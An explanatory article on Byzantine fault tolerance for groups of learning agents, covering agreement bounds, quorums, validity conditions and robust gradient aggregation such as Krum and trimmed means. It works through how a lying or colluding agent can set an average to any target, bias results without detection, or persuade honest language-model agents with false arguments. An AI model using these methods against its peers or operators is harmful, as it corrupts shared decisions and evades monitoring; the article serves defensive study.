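# How groups of learning agents withstand false reports and collusion

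## Kinds of failure and kinds of agent group

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of distributed computing that studies how to keep a group of machines working when some of them behave arbitrarily. A faulty machine may stop, compute a wrong result, or send contradictory messages to different neighbours, and the others must still reach a sound common decision. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals must agree on one plan while communicating only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors trying to stop the loyal ones from agreeing. The generals stand for processors in a computer system that must be very reliable, such as a missile defence network with several computing sites.

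Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, without digital signatures, a group needs more than three times as many members as it has faulty ones if the faulty members can send inconsistent information. It therefore takes at least four processors to tolerate one faulty one. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough, presumably because two good processors outvote a bad one.

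This theory fits learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to data or experience, less well than it fits processors. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes all sound processors produce the same output, which is reasonable if they all work from the same input. Learning agents often work from different data, and some answer the same question differently on different days, so sound agents routinely disagree. Unlike a broken circuit, a learning agent may also have something to gain from a false report. How much of the older theory applies therefore depends on how the agents can fail and what they send each other.

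### Seven agents and one number

Suppose seven agents estimate the same quantity as 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14, and the group must combine these estimates into one number. A majority vote can't settle it, because no value occurs more than twice. The group needs another aggregation rule (a function that turns many reports into one result). The mean is 77/7 = 11, and the median, the middle value in sorted order, is also 11.

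Any of the seven can fail in several ways. The table takes the last agent, which holds 14, as its example.

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Does it have a goal? | The seventh agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash fault | Stops and sends nothing more | No | Never reports |
| Omission fault | Keeps running, but some messages to or from it disappear | No | Reaches three of the others and misses three |
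| Byzantine fault | Anything at all, including lies and coordination with other faulty agents | Possibly; the definition does not require one | Sends 1,000 |
| Honest error | Follows the protocol and reports what it believes, but is mistaken | No goal of its own | Sends 14 when the true value is 11 |
| Strategic misreport | Sends something other than what it observed, computed, prefers or believes, because it gains by doing so | Yes, its own | Sends another number if the result suits it better |
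| Collusion | Chooses its behaviour jointly with a coalition, at the expense of the other agents or of the group's purpose | Yes, the coalition's | Settles with a second agent what both will send |

### Why surviving a crash is not enough

If the seventh agent crashes before it reports, the six remaining estimates add up to 63, and their mean is 10.5. Whichever agent crashes, the mean of the rest lies between 10.5 and about 11.3, so the group loses a little accuracy. The group first has to notice that a report is missing, which in practice means using a time-out. Lamport and colleagues explain that a time-out requires a known limit on how long a message takes and clocks that stay within a known amount of each other.

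Abraham (2019) notes in *The power of the adversary*, a short guide to how researchers model failing parties, that an agent may also crash while it is still sending. If the seventh agent reaches three of the others and then stops, those three compute a mean of 11 and the other three compute 10.5. The agents can repair the split by forwarding what they have received. Every number is genuine, so those missing the 14 can add it to their lists, though the repair takes more rounds if further agents crash during the forwarding. An omission fault produces the same kind of split but can do so again in every round, and in Abraham's definition the agent is unaware of the fault. Proofs about either fault let an imagined adversary choose which messages disappear, so the guarantee covers the worst possible timing, even if it arises by chance.

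If the seventh agent sends 1,000, the sum becomes 1,063 and the mean about 152. The six genuine reports add up to 63, so an agent that knows them can set the mean to any target T by sending 7T − 63. For a mean of 20, it sends 77.

None of the measures for handling crashes helps against a false report. The time-out does not fire, because the report arrives on time. Forwarding spreads the false number to everyone. The six other reports do not outweigh it, because the mean weights every report equally, however extreme. All these measures assume that a machine "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly." Lamport and colleagues describe this assumption as common in computer design, but add that designers cannot rely on it when a system must be extremely reliable. Even if a group loses a member every week for a year and recovers each time, that record is no evidence of what a single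 false report would do to it.

The median does much better. With 1,000 in place of 14 it stays at 11, and whatever number the seventh agent sends, the median stays between 10 and 11. But a robust aggregation rule is not a complete defence, because the seventh agent can equivocate, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. If it sends 9 to three of the others and 1,000 to the remaining three, the first three compute a median of 10 and the rest a median of 11. Either value would be acceptable, but the agents now disagree. Forwarding messages no longer resolves this, because an agent that received 1,000, and then hears from a neighbour that the seventh agent sent 9, cannot tell whether the seventh agent or the neighbour is lying.

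In Abraham's scheme, each kind of corruption includes the milder ones, so a protocol that withstands a given number of Byzantine agents also withstands the same number of crashes. The reverse is not true, as the example shows.

Some engineers, including Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), reserve "Byzantine" for failures that different users of a system perceive differently. That definition includes the equivocating agent but not the agent that sends 1,000 to everybody. The broader sense suits learning agents better, because a consistent lie can distort a mean as badly as an inconsistent one.

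### Where goals come in

A Byzantine fault need not be malicious. Blanton (2026), in slides for a university course on distributed systems, gives three possible causes: a bad bit in memory that reads inconsistently, a program bug, and a malicious process. The cause doesn't matter for an impossibility proof or a worst-case guarantee, but it can greatly affect the choice of defence. Lamport and colleagues discuss signatures, which are extra data that a processor attaches to a message to prove who sent it. To protect against random malfunction, they propose multiplying the message by a secret odd number and using the remainder after division by P, a large power of two, as the signature. A malfunctioning processor then has only a 1/P probability of producing a valid signature for a given message. If someone who wants to disrupt the system is operating the processor, this scheme is not enough,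 and designing the signature becomes a cryptography problem.

Honest error is the hardest class of failure to distinguish from the others by looking at messages. If the true value is 11, two honest agents might report 9 and 14. No one can tell from the number 14 whether its sender measured badly or observed 12 and added 2. Avižienis and colleagues face a similar difficulty with people. They divide non-malicious human faults into accidents and incompetence, but concede that telling the two apart may take a board of inquiry or a court. Honest errors can also share a cause. Four agents that read the same faulty thermometer will agree on a wrong value without coordinating, and four wrong reports out of seven are enough to move the median.

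Strategic agents need their own class because every Byzantine guarantee assumes a limit on the number of faulty members, and no limit below the whole group is believable if every member stands to gain from cheating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) studies services with this problem, such as shared backup, in which the participating machines belong to different people and each owner would like to store less of other people's data. A model with only selfish members also fails, since one broken machine can upset it. The paper's model therefore has three kinds of member: altruistic members, who follow the protocol even against their own interest; rational members, who depart from it if and only if that raises their net benefit; and Byzantine members, who may do anything.

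Whether a member counts as "rational" or "Byzantine" in this model depends partly on what the designer knows. Aiyer and colleagues count a member as Byzantine if it pursues a goal that the designer did not write down, for instance if it values the harm it does. A machine with coherent aims can therefore be classed as Byzantine, just like one with a failing memory chip.

A strategic agent does not have to say anything false, either. In one of their examples, a member should normally pass on a request but may send a time-out notice instead, so that the group can get past a stalled step. A selfish member can send the notice every time to save itself the work. This slows the group down but stays within the rules, and no other member can prove that the notice was inappropriate.

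Colluding agents fit the scheme least well. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational members do not collude, and they classify those that do as Byzantine. This is safe as long as colluders are few, because their model allows Byzantine members to coordinate in any way. But if anyone might profit from joining a coalition, a limit on the number of Byzantine members is again hard to defend, which is the problem the rational class was meant to solve.

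### Safety and liveness

A group can fail at its task by deciding badly or by never deciding. Computer scientists call the corresponding requirements safety and liveness. Safety means that the agents never make wrong or conflicting decisions, and liveness means that they eventually make a decision.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. This means that a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on a group's runs can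 be expressed as a combination of the two.

In the seven-agent example, safety requires that no two honest agents settle on different numbers and that no result be far from the honest estimates. The split between medians of 10 and 11 violates the first requirement, and the mean of 152 violates the second. Liveness requires that every honest agent eventually settle on some number. A group that waits to hear from all seven members loses liveness at the first crash, because it never decides. It remains perfectly safe, since it never reaches a wrong decision, so a claim of safety alone is worth little.

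A finite record of an experiment can show that a group broke a safety property, but it can never show that the group broke a liveness property, because the decision might still have come in the next round. Experimenters therefore set a deadline, such as requiring the agents to decide within fifty rounds. Strictly speaking, this requirement is a safety property, and the number of liveness failures in a study depends partly on the length of the deadline.

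### Three kinds of group

The groups of learning agents that matter here differ mainly in what a report is.

In shared model training, each agent keeps its own data, and all of them improve one model by adjusting its many values, called parameters. In each round, every agent computes and reports a gradient, a list that gives for each parameter how steeply the error on that agent's data rises as the parameter increases. In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a single parameter, this is the same as the seven-agent example. The reports are seven slopes, and an agent that sends 1,000 instead of 14 makes the step almost fourteen times too long. Honest gradients differ because the data differ, so an unusual report may come from the only agent whose data contain something the model has not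 yet learned.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Members of a team can share experience as records of a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. They can also share value estimates, which are forecasts of the total reward still to come from a given situation. Seven agents' estimates for the same situation might range from 9 to 14. The effect of a false report lasts beyond a single bad average, because the other agents use the report to choose their actions, and those actions determine what they experience next. One lie can therefore shape the honest data that the team collects afterwards. An agent can also do harm without sending any message, because its actions change the world in which its teammates are learning.

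Language-model agents, which are programs built on models that generate text, differ from the other groups because they send each other reasons along with their answers. Suppose the seventh agent sends 1,000 with a plausible argument that everyone else has used the wrong unit. If the argument convinces three honest agents to change their estimates to 1,000, four of the seven reports are now 1,000, and so is the median. Only one agent misreported, since the other three sent what they believed. A guarantee that assumes a limit on the number of faulty agents does not cover how many honest agents a faulty one can persuade.

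Language-model agents can also violate a more basic assumption of the classical theory, stated by Lamport and colleagues, that a loyal general executes the algorithm correctly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) had groups of language-model agents try to agree on a number in which none of them had a stake. Across hundreds of simulations, agreement was unreliable even with no Byzantine agent present, and it became less reliable as groups grew. A few Byzantine agents reduced agreement further, mostly by causing time-outs and stalled discussions rather than by subtly corrupting the agreed value. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups that failed to agree even though they had few enough Byzantine members for classical theory to guarantee that a working algorithm exists. In networks where every agent could reach every other, wrapping the agents in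 a conventional filtering algorithm restored agreement. Both experiments used simple numerical tasks, so they provide little evidence about agents with something to gain.

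## What Byzantine agreement guarantees and what it assumes

Forwarding messages could not repair the split between medians of 10 and 11 that the equivocating seventh agent caused. Pease and colleagues worked out when an exchange of messages can close such a gap. Their goal, which they called interactive consistency, is for every honest agent to end up with a list of n values, one per agent, that meets two conditions:

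- All honest agents hold exactly the same list.
- The entry for each honest agent is that agent's own private value.

The honest agents must all have the same entry for a Byzantine agent, but that entry can be anything, and they don't need to identify the faulty agent. If all six honest agents enter 9 for the seventh agent, they all compute a median of 10. If they all enter 1,000, they all compute 11, which is equally acceptable.

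Lamport and colleagues simplified the problem by taking one agent's value at a time. A commander sends an order to the other n − 1 generals, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. Solving this smaller problem n times, with each agent in turn as commander, fills in the whole list.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

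Suppose a commander and two lieutenants can send only unsigned messages, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead have sent the two lieutenants different orders, with Lieutenant 2 repeating his faithfully. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both.

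By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever the other lieutenant tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore send "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper gives the rigorous proof, which rules out a solution even with unlimited rounds of messages.

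The result extends to larger groups. If a procedure let six agents tolerate two Byzantine ones, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six agents. A single traitor would then control only two agents, so the three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument shows that any group of three or more agents needs n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four agents are enough to tolerate one faulty agent because each lieutenant can take a majority of three reports, one from the commander and one from each of the other two lieutenants. If an honest commander sends 10 and one lieutenant forwards it as 1,000, the other two each hold 10, 10 and 1,000 and settle on 10. If the commander lies and sends 9, 10 and 11, the lieutenants forward what they received, so all three hold the same three numbers. No number has a majority, so they all use the same default.

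To tolerate more faults, the lieutenants forward what they heard about what others heard, over f + 1 rounds in all. With seven agents and f = 2, spreading one agent's value takes 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third. Later algorithms need fewer messages, but Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) proved in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* that the number must grow at least as fast as the square of f in the worst case. The only exceptions are trivial problems, in which some fixed answer is always acceptable.

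### What signatures change

Unforgeable signatures remove the ambiguity that kept the three generals from agreeing. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Only the commander could have signed both, so each lieutenant knows that the commander is the traitor, and both apply the same rule for choosing between conflicting orders. Pease and colleagues proved that, with signatures, interactive consistency is possible no matter how many members are faulty.

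That result is about passing on values faithfully, and deciding on one of them is harder. Suppose four agents vote 0 or 1, two of them may be Byzantine, and the group must choose the value all honest agents voted for if they voted the same way. If two signed votes for 0 and two for 1 come in, either pair could be the honest one, so the required answer could be 0 or 1. The signatures are genuine in both cases, so they don't show which pair is honest. This kind of decision therefore needs n > 2f even with signatures.

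The gain from signatures also depends on timing. In many real networks, messages can be delayed unpredictably for an unknown period before delays stabilize, a condition called partial synchrony. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves that under partial synchrony only trivial problems are solvable when n ≤ 3f. In the proof, slow messages keep two groups of honest agents from hearing each other, and the Byzantine agents deal with each group as if the other had gone silent. Signatures do not prevent this, because the Byzantine agents forge nothing. Agents that take anywhere from a second to several minutes to answer are closer to partial synchrony than to the synchronous rounds of the Byzantine generals problem.

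### Quorums

Seven agents can cope with two Byzantine ones among them, even when some messages are late, because two conflicting values cannot both get enough endorsements. Suppose an agent accepts a value once five of the seven have endorsed it, and an honest agent endorses only one value. If five agents endorsed 10 and five endorsed 11, the two groups would share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest agent would have broken the rule by endorsing both values.

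With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, five is the only number of endorsements that works. Two groups of four might share only one member, and that member might be Byzantine. Requiring six endorsements could leave the agents waiting forever, because both Byzantine agents may refuse to answer. In general, two groups of size q share at least 2q − n members, and safety requires this number to exceed f. Liveness requires q to be at most n − f. Both are possible only if 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. With six agents and f = 2, q can be at most 4, and the shared members might be exactly the two Byzantine ones.

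The honest agent in the overlap only has to be consistent. It and the other honest agents in the group of five may be wrong about the value they endorse.

### Agreement on numbers

Agents that exchange measurements or gradients may only need results that are close together. This does not reduce the number of agents required. Lamport and colleagues showed that getting all loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of each other still takes more than 3f generals in total when f are traitors. But it does allow a simpler procedure. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) gives one based on discarding extreme values. Honest agents must finish within a chosen distance ε of each other, at values within the range of the honest agents' starting values.

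In each round, every agent sends its current number to all the others. Each agent then sorts the n numbers it has received and discards the f largest and the f smallest. It selects the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after that, and takes their mean as its new number.

Suppose five honest agents hold 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11, and two Byzantine agents send 1,000 to some of them and 0 to the rest. An agent that received 1,000 twice discards both, along with the two lowest values, 9 and 10. It keeps 10, 11 and 11 and moves to 10.5, the mean of the lowest and highest. An agent that received 0 twice keeps 9, 10 and 10 and moves to 9.5. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has shrunk from 2 to 1. With seven agents and f = 2, this gap at least halves every round, so it falls below 0.1 within five rounds.

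The procedure works because at most f of the numbers are false, so any false number that survives the discarding has an honest number at least as high and one at least as low. The method also extends to networks with no limit on message delay, where exact agreement with a guaranteed finish is impossible even with one faulty member. In these networks, Dolev and colleagues need more than 5f agents, so tolerating two faults requires at least eleven.

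### What counts as a valid decision

Validity ties the decision to the honest agents' inputs. Without it, agents could reach agreement by always deciding on 0, and they would learn nothing from each other. Civit and colleagues define a validity condition as a function val that maps each input configuration c to the set of acceptable decisions, where c lists the honest agents and what each of them proposes. An algorithm satisfies the condition if its honest agents never decide outside val(c). Byzantine agents' proposals do not appear in c because, as *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) explains, an agent that proposes different values to different recipients may have no single "proposed value".

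The forms in use differ greatly in strength. The last column of the table shows which decisions each form allows when the honest agents hold the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11 and two Byzantine agents send 1,000.

| Form of validity | Condition | Acceptable decisions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If all agents are honest and all propose v, they decide v | Any number |
| Strong | If all honest agents propose v, they decide v | Any number |
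| Correct-proposal | The decision is a value that some honest agent proposed | 9, 10 or 11 |
| Convex-hull | The decision lies in the convex hull of the honest proposals (for single numbers, between the lowest and the highest) | Anything from 9 to 11 |
| Median | The decision is close to the median of the honest proposals | Numbers close to 10 |
| Interval | The decision is close to the k-th smallest honest proposal | For k = 4, numbers close to 11 |
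| External | The decision passes a test that all agents know | Whatever passes, possibly 1,000 |

Strong validity, the classical condition, would let this group decide on 1,000. It applies only when all honest agents propose the same value, which is normal for redundant processors but rare for learning agents. A system that achieves Byzantine agreement in this sense may therefore give learning agents almost no protection against a bad value.

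The name alone is also not enough to tell which validity condition an author means. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) uses "strong validity" for what the table calls correct-proposal validity, while *Make Every Word Count* (2022) calls the table's strong validity "strong unanimity".

### Why agreement cannot remove a false input

Suppose the seventh agent observed 12 but enters 14 as its input to the protocol, then follows every step correctly. It sends the same messages as an honest agent that observed 14. The other agents can react only to the messages they receive, so they behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision. Any procedure that kept the false 14 out of the result would also keep out a 14 that an agent had actually observed.

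Adding rounds or members doesn't change this, since the two cases stay identical however long the exchange goes on. Signatures don't change it either, because a signature proves that the seventh agent sent 14 but is no evidence of what it observed. Pease and colleagues note, when they introduce signatures, that a faulty processor may still lie about its own value. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty input device produces meaningless readings, their solution can at most ensure that all processors use the same reading.

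A protocol can limit the damage from false inputs, and Civit and colleagues give the exact limit. Even if every agent appears to behave correctly, up to f of them may be lying about their inputs, and nobody knows which. The decision must therefore be acceptable whichever f or fewer agents are lying.

With the original seven reports (9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14), f = 2 and convex-hull validity, a safe decision must lie between 10 and 11. If the agents that sent 9 and one of the 10s are lying, the honest range starts at 10, and if those that sent 12 and 14 are lying, it ends at 11. This limits how far liars can shift the decision, but it also limits the influence of an honest agent with an unusual observation. Even if the seventh agent really did see 14, and was the only one in a position to see it, the decision cannot exceed 11.

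No algorithm can guarantee correct-proposal validity here. The group can be sure that at least one honest agent proposed a value only if three agents report it, and none of the seven numbers occurs three times. Gradients and free-text answers almost never match exactly, so groups of learning agents will usually have the same problem.

### When evidence from outside can expose the lie

The argument assumes that the agents can rely only on each other's messages, but often they can also check a claim themselves. If an agent claims to have found the factors of a large number, the others can multiply them. External validity builds such a check into the protocol, and *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines it by a test that every agent knows and can compute efficiently. Blockchains, which are shared records of transactions, depend on external validity. Civit and colleagues explain that the machines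 maintaining a blockchain rarely propose identical blocks of transactions, so without a check of the signatures, strong validity would allow a faulty machine's block to be accepted even if it contained wrongly signed transactions.

This objection defeats the argument wherever a test exists. But the test applies to the decision, and an agent can misreport its private input without proposing anything invalid. For example, a machine may propose a correctly signed transaction because it profits from it, and leave out another that it also received. The other agents also have no way to test many of the inputs that a learning agent contributes, such as a sensor reading, a gradient computed on private data or a preference between two plans.

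Agents can sometimes detect a false report by comparing their observations. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate input devices, such as radars, for anything important. If six agents measured the same temperature and got between 9 and 12, a report of 1,000 is almost certainly false. A report of 14 is much harder to judge, and when each agent sees different data, there may be nothing to compare a report with. Comparison also works only if most of the observers are honest and do not share a fault.

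Outside evidence can also be about the agents themselves, such as a monitoring program's guesses about which ones are faulty. *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2025) shows that good guesses reduce the number of rounds needed. If the predictions contain B wrong bits in total, the number of rounds needs to grow only with the smaller of B/n + 1 and f. Even perfect guesses do not improve how the number of messages scales. A monitor that sees only the messages can spot a false input no better than the agents can.

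### Premises that learning agents strain

The protocols above take f as a setting that determines how many rounds they run and how many extreme values they discard. If more than f agents are faulty, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose three of the seven agents send 1,000 while the procedure of Dolev and colleagues still discards two values at each end. An honest agent that receives 9, 10, 10, 11 and three 1,000s keeps 10, 11 and 1,000, and moves to 505. Engineers can use years of service records to estimate how often a processor breaks, but no such records exist for a model released last month, and its behaviour may change with further training or with the messages it reads.

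The limit of f faulty agents also requires fixed identities. Lamport and colleagues assume that a receiver always knows who sent a message. An operator who can enrol as many agents as it likes can exceed any limit. Honest agents also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend entirely on Byzantine intermediaries. Without one, they cannot be sure of agreeing, even with signatures. Many groups of learning agents route every message through one coordinator, so the guarantees hold for them only if that coordinator is honest.

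A process can be faulty only relative to a specification. In the proofs, each honest process is a deterministic machine, and any departure from what that machine would have done is a fault. The instruction "compute the gradient on your own data" is precise enough to be a specification, though nobody can check compliance without seeing the data. "Review this plan carefully" is too vague to be one, so if a language-model agent misses a serious flaw in the plan, the protocol may give no basis for calling its review Byzantine rather than merely poor.

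Honest outputs must also be comparable. Numbers can be sorted, so a protocol can discard the largest two. But a majority vote treats two agents that recommend the same repair in different words as disagreeing, unless the protocol includes a rule for deciding when two texts match. A dishonest agent can word its answer to exploit that rule.

A small number of faulty agents, f, is plausible only if the faults do not share a common cause. If each of seven agents fails independently 5 per cent of the time, three or more fail at once about 0.4 per cent of the time. If all seven are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, they all fail at once 5 per cent of the time.

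### How much of collusion is new

The proofs already let all f Byzantine agents coordinate fully, so collusion belongs on this list only with qualification. Lamport and colleagues allow traitors to forge each other's signatures, explicitly so that they can collude. If two of seven agents conspire and the protocol tolerates two faults, every guarantee above still holds.

The guarantee does not hold if three agents in that group are faulty, whether they conspire or fail separately. Self-interest makes it more likely that three agents will conspire.

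Even a coalition within the limit can shift the result in its favor without breaking any rule. In the earlier example, the honest values are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11. Suppose two colluding agents prefer a high result. If both report 11 to everyone and otherwise follow the protocol, all the honest agents arrive at 10.5 after one round. If both had reported 9, the result would have been 9.5. Both outcomes satisfy agreement and convex-hull validity, and no record of the messages would show that anyone had cheated. The spread of the honest values limits the colluders' influence, but that spread can be large among learning agents because their data differ.

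## False reports in shared model training

Agents that train a model through one coordinator don't need to reach agreement among themselves. Each agent sends its gradient only to the coordinator, which sends everyone the same updated model, so a Byzantine agent cannot send conflicting reports to different agents. It can still send the coordinator a false gradient. Agreement would not prevent this, so protection has to come from the aggregation rule, which the coordinator uses to combine the gradients.

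### One round of training

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies the standard arrangement, in which the coordinator starts each round by sending the current parameters θ to all n agents. Each honest agent computes its gradient on a fresh random sample of its data and sends it to the coordinator. The coordinator counts any missing gradient as zero, combines the gradients with an aggregation rule F, and replaces θ with θ − γF(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is a small positive step size.

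In federated training, the agents may be phones or hospitals that do not share their data. Each agent usually takes several training steps on its own data before reporting, and it sends updated parameters instead of a single gradient. The coordinator still has to combine reports it cannot check.

Blanchard and colleagues rejected the classical remedy of having machines duplicate each other's work. Sharing the work is pointless if every agent repeats every computation, and agents that merely agree on which update to apply cannot tell whether its proposer computed it from real data.

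The mean fails here just as it did for seven numbers, when a liar could set it to any target T by sending 7T − 63. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights. To make the result equal any vector U, the last agent sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Changing the weights doesn't help unless the coordinator gives the liar a weight of zero, which requires identifying the liar. The liar must know the other gradients to use the formula, but even without knowing them it can wreck the average by sending a huge vector.

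### Rules that resist extreme gradients

The main robust rules either treat each parameter separately or use the distances between whole gradients. ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between vectors a and b.

- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter, take the median of the n reported values.
- **Coordinate-wise trimmed mean:** for each parameter, sort the n values, discard the f largest and the f smallest, and average the remaining n − 2f.
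- **Geometric median:** find the vector y that minimises ‖y − g₁‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖.
- **Krum:** give each gradient gᵢ the score s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ nearest to it, and output the gradient with the lowest score.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, ignores distant gradients because two liars working together can defeat a simpler rule that counts them. That rule picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and it can withstand one liar. Suppose five honest agents report 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11. One liar sends 1,000, and its accomplice sends the mean of all seven numbers, about 175. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a coordinator using the simpler rule picks 175. Krum would reject it because its three nearest reports are all more than 160 away.

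An example with two parameters shows how the rules differ. Five honest agents send (9, 1), (10, 2), (10, 3), (11, 1) and (11, 3), whose mean is (10.2, 2). Two Byzantine agents each send (1000, −1000) first and then (11, 1). The table gives each rule's output, with its distance from the honest mean in brackets.

| Rule | Both liars send (1000, −1000) | Both liars send (11, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (293, −284) [402] | (10.4, 1.7) [0.4] |
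| Coordinate-wise median | (11, 1) [1.3] | (11, 1) [1.3] |
| Trimmed mean | (10.7, 1.3) [0.8] | (10.7, 1.3) [0.8] |
| Geometric median | (10.7, 1.5) [0.7] | (10.7, 1.4) [0.8] |
| Krum | (10, 2) [0.2] | (11, 1) [1.3] |

Krum does best against the huge lie. The gradient (10, 2) has squared distances of 1, 2 and 2 to its three nearest neighbours, so its score is 5, while each liar's gradient scores almost four million. The modest lie reverses the order of the rules, and the plain mean has the smallest error. Three gradients are now identical at (11, 1), each with a score of 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, and Krum picks one of them. No rule that uses only the gradients could have singled out the lies, because an honest agent sent the same vector.

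### How much error a robust rule allows

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robust averaging by a bound on that distance. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any subset S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where the sum runs over S and x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. If the agents in S are the honest ones, the left side is the rule's squared error, and the right side is κ times the spread of the honest reports. The bound has to hold for every possible S because nobody knows which agents are honest. In the example, the honest spread is 1.36 and the median's squared error is 1.64, so the ratio is about 1.2. The plain mean has no finite κ at all, since a single liar can make its error as large as it likes.

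No rule can bring κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose five agents report 0 and two report 1, with f = 2. The five zeros might be the honest reports, and since they have no spread, the rule must output exactly 0. But two of the zeros might be lies, in which case the honest reports are three zeros and two ones. Their mean is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16, and their spread is 0.24. κ must therefore be at least 0.16/0.24, or 2/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for seven agents.

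Allouah and colleagues prove the following values of κ for the rules defined above, except that they use a version of Krum that discards only the f farthest gradients. The last two columns give each formula's value for a small group and a large one.

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 1,000, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r), where r = f/(n − 2f) | 6.7 | 0.06 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 11.1 | 4.1 |
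| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 10 | 6.1 |
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.67 | 0.01 |

These guarantees are loose for seven agents. With the honest spread of 1.36, the median's guarantee allows an error of up to 3.9, although any two honest gradients in the example are less than 3 apart.

In the large group, the trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee, and its actual error can also be much smaller. Suppose 500 honest agents report −1, another 500 report 1, and one liar also reports 1. The honest mean is 0. Both medians and Krum output 1, because the liar's report makes 1 the majority value. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end and outputs about 0.001. However small the share of Byzantine agents, the medians and Krum can be off by an amount comparable to the full spread of the honest reports.

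A bound on one round also limits the damage to the finished model. After T rounds, Allouah and colleagues guarantee a set of parameters at which the squared length of the honest agents' average gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T.

G² is the largest spread of the honest gradients at any parameters, and L limits how fast gradients change as the parameters change. ℓ₀ − ℓ* is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, where loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. As training continues, the second term disappears and 4κG² remains.

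### What differing data cost

If all honest agents computed their gradients on the same data, G would be zero, and any rule with a finite κ would eventually reach parameters where the honest gradient is zero. In practice, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly pensioners, so their gradients differ in every round, no matter how carefully they compute them.

This is the same problem as that of the agent that alone observed 14. In shared model training, no algorithm can avoid an error of order (f/n)·G² because of it.

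Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the cost can be higher still, because a fixed limit G on the spread is often unrealistic. Take two honest agents that fit a single parameter θ. The loss of one is θ²/2, so its gradient is θ, and the other's data do not depend on θ, so its gradient is always 0. The spread is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore allow the spread to grow with the length of the average honest gradient, ‖∇L_H(θ)‖:

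average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

Under this condition they prove that no algorithm can guarantee anything unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Even below that threshold, the finished model's loss can exceed the honest minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. With B = 0, the threshold is the familiar one half. For 20 agents with four Byzantine ones, the middle factor is 1/3 if B² = 0 and 1 if B² = 2. A fifth Byzantine agent then brings the group to its threshold of one quarter, and the possible error has no limit.

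The proof uses two situations with identical reports. One group of f agents has data that favour parameters at a point z, another group of f agents favours 0, and the rest favour 0 only weakly. Either group of f might be Byzantine. If the agents favouring z are honest, the model should move towards z, but if they are lying, it should stay at 0. Any output from the algorithm is therefore bad in at least one of the two situations. B controls how weak the remaining agents' preferences can be, and therefore how far z can be from 0.

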